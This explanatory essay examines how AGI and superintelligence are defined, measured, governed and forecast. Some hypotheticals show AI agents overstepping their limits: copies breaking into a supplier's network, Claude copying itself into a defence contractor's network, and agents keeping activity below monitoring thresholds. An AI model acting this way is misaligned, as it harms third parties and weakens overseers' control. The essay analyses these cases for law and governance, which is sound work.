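Whether this isolated system "could" destroy humanity depends on what access the definition assumes. If only its present access counts, plugging in a cable might turn it into a superintelligence without making it any more intelligent. Counting any possible access would ignore the containment that may be keeping people safe. Better security at banks, laboratories and power stations could also stop a system from qualifying, even though the system had not changed.

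| Hypothetical system | Best at practically every field | Better than organised groups | Able to defeat authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched at hacking and deception, mediocre elsewhere | No | No | Possibly |
| Slightly better than the best person at every task, but one copy working at human speed | Yes, if no large margin is required | No | Probably not |
| Better than any institution at intellectual work, but isolated | Yes | Yes | Not with its present access |

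The single copy in the middle row is unlikely, because anyone with enough computers can copy software. Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Whether to count those copies as one system is a separate question about whose capability is being measured.

### Mathematics as a hard case

In 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September OpenAI released a solution, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a proof that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger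 solution on 20 November.

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dates from 1859 and carried a $1 million prize (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Genewein and colleagues list further results from the year, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI.

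AI contributed to a result on the Riemann hypothesis that the whole mathematical profession had failed to achieve in more than 160 years. For that one problem, the result comes close to meeting even the organised-effort standard. The match is inexact because nobody ever assigned tens of thousands of experts to the problem for a decade, and because Alpöge shares the credit with Claude.

Current systems probably do not meet a definition that requires superhuman ability in every field. Genewein and colleagues describe today's models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent on a test of automation tasks, which is hard to reconcile with being better than the best people at practically everything. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets a somewhat lower bar: an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across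 most relevant fields. His examples of what it could do include proving unsolved theorems, which AI has now done, and writing extremely good novels.

*AI as IA* notes that Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one area but are useless outside it. A chess program fits this description, but Claude does not, because the model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis also writes software and drafts letters. Claude is a general system with uneven abilities, so it does not clearly fit either of Bostrom's two categories.

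The proofs also leave some doubt about scientific creativity, which Bostrom's 1998 definition names. Genewein and colleagues use Margaret Boden's distinction between finding something new within an existing way of thinking and creating a new way of thinking. They place AI's achievements, including its new theorems, mostly in the first group. They also cite a test from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he thought it clearly could not. The Riemann proof might contain an idea of that importance, but this will be hard to tell because the proof is unreadable to humans, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

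A definition of superintelligence needs some requirement of breadth. If excellence in one field were enough, chess programs would have counted as superintelligent for decades. But requiring excellence in every field may demand too much. A system that doubled the pace of every science but was bad at writing jokes would change the world more than most inventions, and that weakness should not matter to a regulator. Mathematics alone cannot determine how much breadth to require.

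### Measurement above the human range

Most tests of AI rely on people to write the answers, grade the work or provide scores for comparison. Once two systems outperform everyone, a percentile among humans can no longer separate them, even if one is far better. Genewein and colleagues say that no benchmark yet measures general superhuman performance. Testing their own definition directly would be impractical because it would involve large organisations of experts over long periods.

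Testers can do without a human comparison on some problems because a solution is much easier to check than to find. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day after Alpöge's announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had confirmed the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their "full confidence" that it is correct. Yates points out that people must still check that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do that without reading the whole proof.

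A checked proof shows that a previously unsolved problem has been solved, but not how reliably the system solves such problems, unless its developer also discloses the failures. Even then, the failures are hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is. Genewein and colleagues see promise in SuperARC, a benchmark that generates puzzles at controlled levels of complexity and so could keep getting harder after people can no longer solve them. Neither method would help much in measuring general wisdom or social skills, which have no equivalent of a proof checker.

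Head-to-head contests can rank systems without any human ceiling. Chess uses the Elo rating system, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Suppose system A is 400 points above the best human, and system B is 400 points above A. Each is expected to score about 91 per cent against the one below. The formula then predicts that B would score about 99 per cent against the human, though the two have never played.

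Such predictions can fail if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which happens when players exploit particular weaknesses. Contests also need a clear winner. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert commentators but turned out to be highly effective. A contest between two economic policies might not produce a clear result that would show experts they were wrong, and human judges could prefer the more familiar policy.

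Testers can also compare how much time or money a system and a group of people need to produce work of the same quality. If a team takes five years to design a chip and an AI takes a month, the AI is 60 times as fast. This comparison is useful for judging industrial or military advantage, but it shows only that the system can do human work faster or for less money. The ratio cannot be calculated for a task that people have never completed.

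Another problem with cost ratios is that they change when computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a $1 billion workload would cost about $250,000 after six years. If wages stayed the same, the system's cost advantage over people would grow roughly 4,000-fold without the system becoming any more intelligent.

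*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to make "better" precise with statistics. Among other conditions, its top level requires a system to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. For each family, the margin is

*m* = (system's average − experts' average) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks in the family and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores. The paper suggests requiring *m* to be at least 2. Suppose a system leads by 1 point and *s* is 10. With 25 tasks, *m* is 0.5 and the system fails. With 900 tasks, *m* is 3 and it passes. Statistical significance shows that a lead is probably real, but not that it is large, so a long enough test could certify a superintelligence that is barely better than the experts. A definition that says "greatly exceeds" needs a minimum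 lead as well.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing human performance as the reference point with a measure of how quickly and efficiently a system adapts to important new tasks, including tasks outside the human domain. This extends Chollet's emphasis on learning to tasks that people cannot learn. Using the measure would still require deciding which tasks are important.

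### One scale or two thresholds

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) notes that people often see AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, and he places superintelligence far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues instead treat AGI and ASI as regions of a continuum based on Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence. AGI performs at around the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI performs far above that level. The continuum ends at AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score but that no computer can run exactly.

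Genewein and colleagues set no exact scores for AGI or ASI, because they only need a large gap between the two to discuss how AI might get from one to the other. That is reasonable in research, but a court or a forecaster would need a boundary, and the continuum has none. For example, they say that a system at the level of human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it would fall short of their own definition.

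Uneven abilities also make it harder to separate AGI from ASI. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. If a definition of AGI requires median human performance on every task, a system that lags on only one won't qualify until it catches up, and by then it may be better than anyone at most of the others. AGI and ASI could therefore arrive close together under this rule, though AGI could come years earlier if the definition required only most tasks. The ability to defeat human authorities has no fixed place on the scale, because a system with a few dangerous skills might have it before anyone had built AGI.

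Some definitions of ASI remove the distinction between AGI and ASI by using the phrase "match or exceed". Matching or exceeding the human level is also the usual condition for AGI, so a system exactly as good as a person would count as superintelligent. The phrase appears in both the Sanders–Casar summary and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. This is less of a problem in the bill, because its U.S. Senate text also requires long periods of autonomous operation and a potential to escape human control.

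Legislators may have good reason to act at the human level, since an AGI that could do AI research might quickly produce an ASI, but they can do so without changing what ASI means. Scher and colleagues reserve the term for systems able to destroy humanity and separately restrict work that leads toward them, to stop progress before AGI can automate AI research. Keeping the two terms distinct also helps forecasters, for whom "ASI by 2030" and "AGI by 2030" should be different predictions.

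The word "superintelligence" may soon no longer even imply a comparison with human ability. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US government documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) points out that the word already means intelligence that surpasses human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that idea. *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (RTL Today, 2026) reports that he hoped other countries would adopt the name.

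If people came to use "superintelligence" broadly enough, the word would cover even a spam filter. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms according to their widely shared "ordinary meaning". A statute that defines superintelligence would be partly protected against such a change in usage, but a contract that uses the word without defining it might come to cover ordinary software.

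## Whose capability is measured: one model, many agents or people with AI

A definition of AGI or ASI also has to specify whose capability counts. A model may fail a test on its own but pass it with a web browser. A group of agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals through a series of actions, may pass a test that every member fails. Bostrom's 1998 definition allows a superintelligence to be one computer, many networked computers or cultured brain tissue. A forecaster may not care which of these arrives first, but a regulator who wants to inspect or stop a system needs to know what it consists of and who runs it.

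### Source types

| Source type | What produces the result | Whom a regulator could order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A trained model working without outside help | The developer or whoever runs the model |
| Model with tools | A model plus software for searching, running code or keeping notes | The developer or the firm that added the tools |
| Group of agents | Agents that divide work and exchange results | Possibly several firms, none of which controls the whole group |
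| Company using AI | People who set goals, delegate to AI and check its work | The company |
| Brain emulation | Software that reproduces a particular brain | Whoever runs the software |
| Biological enhancement | A person with improved mental abilities | Nobody, in most legal systems |
| Better organisation | People with better ways of working together | The organisation |

The last three rows come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists them as routes to superintelligence alongside AI and brain-computer interfaces, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom explains that emulation would involve preserving a brain, slicing it thinly, scanning the slices and running a model of its connections on a powerful computer. He expects this to require very sophisticated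 technology but no deep new theory. According to *SRG 4*, another guide to the book, he thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He thinks brain implants are less promising because they carry health risks and would have to compete with the eyes and ears people already have.

Most definitions of ASI exclude genetically enhanced people because of the word "artificial". Brain emulations are harder to classify because they are software but get their abilities from a human brain.

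### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom also distinguishes three ways of being superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a third guide from the series, explains that each kind suits different tasks, though any could eventually produce the others.

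The collective kind depends on dividing the work. Suppose a project would take one agent 1,000 days, and 100 of those days consist of steps that each depend on the one before. If *n* copies share the rest equally, the project takes

100 + 900/*n* days

Suppose a project would take one agent 1,000 days, and 100 of those days are work that can't be divided among copies. A thousand copies would finish in 100.9 days, and no number of extra copies could get the time below 100. A single copy running ten times as fast would finish in 100 days. Real groups also lose time to communication. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could therefore do anything a collective one could, at least as well. Neither more copies nor more speed would help if the project needed an idea that the agent could never have.

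### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

Kuipers (2012) argues that people who worry about intelligent robots taking over have overlooked corporations, which are artificial agents that already exist. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) similarly argues that if intelligence is the ability to solve previously unseen problems, a corporation is intelligent, even when it is too complex for any one manager to control.

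Like any organised group, a large company can match its best member at each task and far outdo any individual at some. If a definition of superintelligence requires only results better than the best person's, regardless of what produces them, the company arguably qualifies over a wide range of work.

In 1998, Bostrom gave two reasons for not counting companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He said that they are not "intellects", and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A purely capability-based definition cannot use the first reason, because it concerns what kind of thing a company is. The second reason concerns capability, but a company can hold a conversation by having its best speaker talk for it. It would then converse as well as one person, which would still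 not make it "much smarter" than the best brains in practically every field.

Speed is a clearer difference. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that no number of people working together could program an operating system in one minute. In a more ordinary example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone steals chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as fast as any other person, but the company adds no thinking at that moment. Any intelligence it contributed went into its procedures months or years earlier.

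Companies also have to recruit and train each new engineer, however good their existing ones are, whereas a software developer can copy an AI agent whenever there is a computer to run the copy.

Copies may also agree about their goals more than employees, who have their own careers and families. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect copies of one model to conflict less with each other, and a coordinating agent to deal with all of them directly instead of through layers of managers. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that a cluster of AIs may share identical goals or have competing ones. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that quirks in a base model can spread to every agent built on it, so copies might agree because they all made the same mistake.

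The last difference concerns work that people can't divide among themselves. AISafety.info says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. This thought experiment is slightly unfair because a rich company would try to hire Einstein, though it could do so only if such a person existed. A company can do indivisible work no better than the best person available, a limit that a quality superintelligence would not have.

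Companies are strong examples of collective intelligence, and AISafety.info accepts that they are superintelligent in a limited sense. They do not meet the organised-effort definition of ASI, which uses large groups of experts as its comparison class. Comparing companies with ASI is useful to lawyers whether or not companies count as superintelligent. Kolt observes that human law has dealt with entities of superhuman capability, including governments and corporations, for centuries, and calls the law's record "mixed".

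### AGI as a network of agents

AI makes it harder to decide what counts as part of a company. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation, so a firm becomes more intelligent when it buys better AI. Kolt describes a start-up whose only person is its founder, who gives initial instructions to three agents that do nearly all the work. One does market research, another builds a prototype and the third prepares financial forecasts, all without human oversight.

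Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AGI may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their small-scale example, a coordinating agent has to produce a financial report. It sends a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. It then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. A network that could handle every task people routinely perform in this way would meet their definition of AGI.

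They give two main reasons to expect such networks. First, agents have uneven skills, so they gain by using each other's, and shared communication standards now make that easier. Second, the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, which favours specialists. The first reason has weakened since December 2025 as individual models have become more capable. The second would hold even if one model could do everything, since a business would still prefer a cheaper agent for reading invoices.

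A network of agents could become more capable without anyone intending it. Skills could accumulate gradually, or a better coordinator could raise the whole network's ability at once. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that testing each agent's safety separately does not show that the system they form is safe.

Human participants complicate the definition. Tomašev and colleagues admit that AGI may be easy to achieve if people can supply whatever the agents lack. They would still call a network AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives and gave people only narrow or physical tasks. Kolt's start-up does not qualify under this rule, since its founder chose the objective. The rule is hard to apply because most groups of agents start from some human instruction, and "make me money" leaves much more to the agents than a detailed business plan does. A UK bill's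 test of whether a system acts "independently" raises the same difficulty.

### A thousand copies

In an invented example, Alder develops an agent, Birch sells software that coordinates copies of it, and Cedar hires a thousand copies through Birch. A test of AGI consists of hard problems from many fields, and the pass mark is 60 per cent. One copy working alone solves 0.5 per cent of the problems. Birch's software gives each problem to every copy and uses a reliable checker to pick out a correct answer if any copy produces one.

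If each copy of a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is 1 − 0.995^*n*. But copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, its average score is still 0.5 per cent, but the group can never score more than 50 per cent.

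| Number of copies | Score if attempts are independent | Score if half the problems are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

The full group passes easily in one case and fails in the other. Alder could not tell which case it was in by testing one copy, and would learn almost nothing more by testing ten. An evaluator therefore has to test the group at about the size customers will use, with the same coordinator, tools and budget. Testing several sizes also helps, because the trend suggests whether a customer with more computers could cross the threshold. If people take part, the evaluator should record what they contribute and repeat the test without them.

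Now suppose the group scores 99 per cent. Whether it counts as AGI or ASI depends partly on how each definition treats groups.

| Definition | One copy | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | No | Yes, if the problems represent most valuable work, because the Charter refers to "systems" |
| 2019 OpenAI–Microsoft contract | No | Open to dispute, because the contract refers to "a" system |
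| Levels of AGI | No | Probably, if the group can also learn new skills |
| Cognitive test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Unclear, since coordination may hide weaknesses in each copy |
| Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence | No | Only if the group is an "intellect" and far better than the best people |
| Organised-effort definition of ASI | No | Only if it also beats large groups of experts |
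| Patchwork AGI | No | Yes, if its abilities are broad enough |

A licensing law that tested one copy at a time would miss what the group can do, whichever definition in the table it used. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws whose legal category is a poor proxy for what legislators wanted to control. Here the category would be the individual model, while legislators would want to control what people can do with many copies of it.

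Testing is harder when agents from many firms interact on an open network, because no company can hand the network over to an evaluator. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring it instead. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Some measures would have to stay secret, since agents might otherwise keep their activity just below a known threshold.

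### What a capability score leaves out

Even an accurate score for the group would not show how much supervision it needs or what it can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose rating four properties from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines an agent's power over its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity rises as an agent breaks objectives into more parts and balances them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

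| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are rated equally general, but Claude scores higher on every other dimension. Tools explain only part of that gap, since the models also differ. The Waymo car is less general than either chatbot, so it is further from AGI. It still scores highest for autonomy and efficacy because it drives on public roads without a human at the wheel. A transport regulator would learn more from those two scores than from its generality.

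The efficacy scale places both limited power over physical objects and complete control of a simulation at level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as a rough guide that needs refinement. Still, it would help describe the isolated superintelligence that answers written questions from a guarded computer. Its generality could be 5 while its efficacy was much lower, and connecting it to the internet would raise its efficacy without changing its generality.

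For Cedar's thousand copies, the profile would show whether coordination lets them pursue more complex goals and whether Cedar has connected them to anything important, but not how many copies there are or who owns them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and suggest reassessing agents regularly in each deployment. Regular reassessment seems sensible here because the group can double in size overnight.

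### Finding a responsible person

Suppose Cedar's copies break into a supplier's network while working on a problem. A California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Alder, Birch and Cedar would all lose that defence, but the law has no rule for dividing liability among several companies.

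Srinivasan names three possible rules, which can give very different results. Say the supplier loses $10 million, a court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to Birch, 30 to Alder and 10 to Cedar, and Birch is bankrupt. Under proportional fault, the supplier recovers $4 million. Under joint and several liability, it can recover the full $10 million from Alder or Cedar. The third rule presumes that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise, which would do little to help the supplier when that developer is Birch.

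The companies are known in this example, but a coordinator can also pick agents from other firms while it works, so that no person chose the combination. Srinivasan notes that most systems keep no adequate record of what passes between agents, so a court has little basis for dividing the blame. The proposed remedy is to require a log of every handoff and a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer.

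Arbel and colleagues think that this would solve only half the problem. They imagine a household where the user accepts Claude's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents no longer exist. They distinguish "thin" identity, which would connect each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which would pick out a lasting AI actor with goals coherent enough that a penalty could change its behaviour.

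Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that AIs run and humans own. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, so courts would not have to decide whether eighteen Claudes are one agent or many. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that the owners would be on record and that the entity's assets could be confiscated. Arbel and colleagues predict that AIs in charge of those assets would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. This prediction is the most speculative part of the proposal, because it depends on how AIs would respond to incentives that do not yet exist.

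Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects to legal personhood for AI. Corporate decisions ultimately trace back to people, whereas even an AI's makers may not understand its actions, and the people behind it could use its legal status to escape blame. Public ownership records answer part of this objection, but knowing the owner's name does not help a victim if the entity has no assets and the owner is not liable for its debts.

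There is a good case for leaving the source of the capability out of the definition. If ASI had to be a single model, a developer could avoid the law by dividing its system into parts, and legislators would have to amend the definition for each new design. But Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in a mature economy of agents as a "state of affairs", and an inspector can only serve an order on a person or organization. A statute could address both concerns by applying its capability threshold to any combination of AI systems and assigning duties separately. It could require Birch, for example, to test the group because Birch decides how the copies work together. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might also emerge without a central coordinator, and the statute would then have to make someone else responsible.

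## How the wording of a definition moves a forecast

The wording of a milestone can move its forecast date by decades. In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey described much the same milestone once in terms of tasks and once in terms of occupations, and the resulting forecasts were almost 70 years apart.

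Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecast, this had a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2047. They defined "full automation of labor" as the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This had a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2116. In both cases, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

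An occupation is roughly a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The wording for occupations is, if anything, slightly less demanding, because it requires only that somebody could build the machines.

### Why the two dates differ

Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Half received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, such as the number of years until a 50 per cent chance. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The question format also had a large effect. Given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, respondents who supplied years put the 50 per cent date 17 years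 away, and those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away.

The gap between tasks and occupations is already present in the raw answers, so averaging the two formats does not explain it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among respondents who gave years, the median wait for a 50 per cent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

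Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. But before estimating when all labour would be automated, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and their answers count against this explanation. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Construction and repair jobs were not in the top five.

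Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers, which could arrive long after the technology because firms may have reasons to keep workers it could replace. This explanation is plausible but hard to check.

Only the task question told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. A researcher who expected a great war might therefore have given a later date for occupations. But disruption would have to be very likely to explain the whole gap. By Adamczewski's figures, the task forecast reaches 80 per cent in 2110. For disruption alone to lower that to about 50 per cent, respondents would have to believe there was an almost 40 per cent chance of some catastrophe stopping AI research for the rest of the century.

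Question order seems a more promising explanation. Respondents who estimated when full automation would arrive had just done the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of the hardest job to automate. Those who were asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have thought of a typical task. This matters because a forecast about everything depends on the last item to become automatable. Suppose there are 20 difficult occupations, each with a 95 per cent chance of being automatable by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are automatable by then is 36 per cent.

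Another result suggests that respondents did not search for the hardest task. They expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years later than their forecast for machines doing every task better than people. The gap is well within the uncertainty, but the forecast for all tasks should not be earlier than the forecast for one of them.

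The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), includes a third estimate. Respondents judged what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median wait of 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This gives some support to the earlier date, but each answer covers only one area, so the estimate has the same weakness as thinking about a typical task.

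Adamczewski combines the two questions into one forecast, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. This usefully takes both answers into account, since the task date has received far more publicity than the occupation date. But if respondents understood the questions as describing different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski also advises against reducing the results to a single year because the experts disagree so much. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1 and 60 per cent.

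Respondents disagree especially sharply about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, their individual forecasts form two large clusters, one near 0 per cent and the other near 100. The date of 2116 falls between the two groups and is close to the views of few people in either. The groups may disagree about AI, or they may have read the question differently, and the survey does not show which.

### Two lists of conditions on Metaculus

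A forecaster can reduce such ambiguity by replacing "every task" with a short list of tests. Two well-known questions on the forecasting website Metaculus do this, one for the first "weakly general" AI system and one for the first "general" one. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes the tests for the weaker system as things a typical college-educated person could easily do. The tests for the stronger system are things that at least some people could do.

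| Area | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test everyday knowledge through ambiguous sentences | Average at least 90 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with at least 75 in each |
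| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robotic hands |

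In both cases, a single system has to meet all four conditions. A company could not combine a chatbot with a separate game-playing program.

Today's leading models almost certainly have the ability that the language, knowledge, mathematics and programming conditions were meant to test. A model that solves open research problems in mathematics can pass a school exam in the subject. Yet it may still fail the condition as written, which limits the number of SAT exams in the training data to rule out memorised answers. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably include more than ten SAT exams, so the limit now risks excluding every strong model.

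The game condition is also plausibly within reach. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence of the ability, but the question names *Montezuma's Revenge*, so resolving it requires a result on that game.

The conversation condition in the weaker question is based on the Loebner Silver Prize, but the prize was last held in 2019, in a very different format. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls this condition the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the system fail. Another question on the site, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". Its handful of forecasters had given a median date of July 2031. The "weakly general" question avoids that result because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but somebody has to decide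 which tests are of that type.

Assembling the model car is the main remaining obstacle in the stronger question, so the forecast depends on robotics, which may progress at a different speed from software. A person who expects AI to do all office work by 2029 but expects robots to stay clumsy until 2040 should answer 2040. A reader who sees 2040 on a chart labelled "AGI" will probably misunderstand it.

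Either question can resolve without anyone running the tests, if developers confidently and credibly state that an existing system meets the conditions, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote that one does. This makes the questions less likely to stay open forever for lack of a test, but it gives developers, who have products to sell, some influence over the result.

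### A panel that judges its own question

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with unusually good records in forecasting contests) about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

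This definition fills several gaps in the OpenAI Charter's. It specifies which workers count, what share of their tasks the system must master and how much it may cost. It also fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard does not rise as professionals improve with AI's help. The cost condition is much looser than the one in the AI Impacts survey, where the machine has to be cheaper than the worker. However, the definition is strict in requiring "every" occupation, because a single profession that is hard to automate could keep it from being met for years.

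The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI, as judged by most panellists, will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

Experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050 only on the condition that it arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives an overall chance of about 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 per cent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the chance would reach 50 per cent in about 2057. This calculation is rough, because the medians of two answers need not combine as one person's answers would, but it suggests that headlines that omit the condition make AGI seem about seven years closer.

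The question would resolve when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. This avoids the need to test a system in every occupation, which nobody could afford, but it also means panellists are predicting what their colleagues will say. A panellist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, but that the others will dispute it until 2040, should answer 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this distinction before. It revised *Introducing LEAP*, its post and report on the panel, after readers pointed out that the report had misdescribed a question of this kind.

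Comparisons between individual forecasters are harder still, because few of them answer the same question. FutureSearch, which tracks how well-known forecasters change their minds, placed them all under one definition, in which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It concedes that for some of them this is "a bit of a stretch". Changes in one person's forecasts are probably still informative, as long as that person's definition stays the same. Differences between people are less reliable, because two forecasters who expect the same future but use different definitions could appear years apart on the chart.

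### How recent forecasts turned out

We can't yet score forecasts for 2050, but we can now score many shorter-term ones. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
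| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
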